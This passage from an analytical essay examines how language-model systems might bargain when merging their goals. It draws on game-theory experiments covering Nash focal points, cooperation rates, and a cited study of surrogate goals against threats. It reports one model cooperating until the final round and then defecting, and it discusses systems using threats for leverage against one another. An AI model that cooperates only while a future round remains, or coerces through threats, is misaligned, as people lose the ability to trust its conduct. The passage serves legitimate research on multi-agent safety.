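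Habits may matter because calculation alone doesn't determine the weight w. Every point on the frontier corresponds to some weight, and every way of dividing the pie in the Nash demand game is an equilibrium, so even two agents that calculate perfectly need to expect the same division. Treutlein thinks the Nash bargaining solution could serve as a focal point, because it follows from simple axioms that similar agents would probably find independently. Systems trained on much the same text might share such expectations from the start, and a shared habit would then be useful to both sides.

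Greater capability hasn't so far removed the differences between developers' models. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, was further from an equal split in self-play than Alibaba's smaller models. Bargaining habits would matter most if companies let systems like today's language models negotiate how to merge their goals, because they might agree on weights before anyone had replaced those habits with something better.

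The opposing case is that a system with a permanent stake in the result has every reason to calculate carefully instead of relying on habit. Affonso's 25 models already behave alike in games with a right answer. Their coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, while their cooperation rates differed 48-fold. In the chip-trading game of Qian and colleagues, the Bayesian agents, which calculate their offers, gained the most. The language models tended to make concessions to get offers accepted, which Qian and colleagues say invites exploitation. Sixty steps of training turned a Qwen3 buyer that earned almost nothing into one that beat much larger models. A system preparing for a merger could train in the same way, or hand the talks to a purpose-built program.

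Some models' cooperation may also depend on expecting another round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until the last round of Affonso's games and then stopped. Merger talks have no next round, since the original systems hand over everything once they agree. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated more than half the time in the last round, so its cooperation might carry over better to a merger, but Affonso notes that it may not have applied backward induction.

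Calculation would probably remove the plain mistakes, such as accepting a loss, ignoring a good fallback or drifting towards the first number named. It would help less with choosing units, or choosing between the Nash solution and a rival such as Kalai–Smorodinsky. Neither choice has a single right answer, so conventions are likely to last longest there. The percentages measured between 2023 and 2026 therefore predict merger weights poorly, and the models' reliance on whatever answer looks obvious predicts them somewhat better.

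Most of the bargaining experiments contain no threats, which could overturn these conclusions. A system that can credibly threaten another lowers the other's disagreement payoff and so increases its own weight under the Nash solution. Treutlein shows that when the disagreement point comes from threats, the solution can leave a party worse off than if everyone had pursued their own goals. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make carried-out threats less harmful, in which an agent treats a threat to burn money just like a threat to hurt its user. They found across 101 scenarios that fine-tuning and step-by-step scaffolding produced this behaviour much more reliably than a simple prompt.
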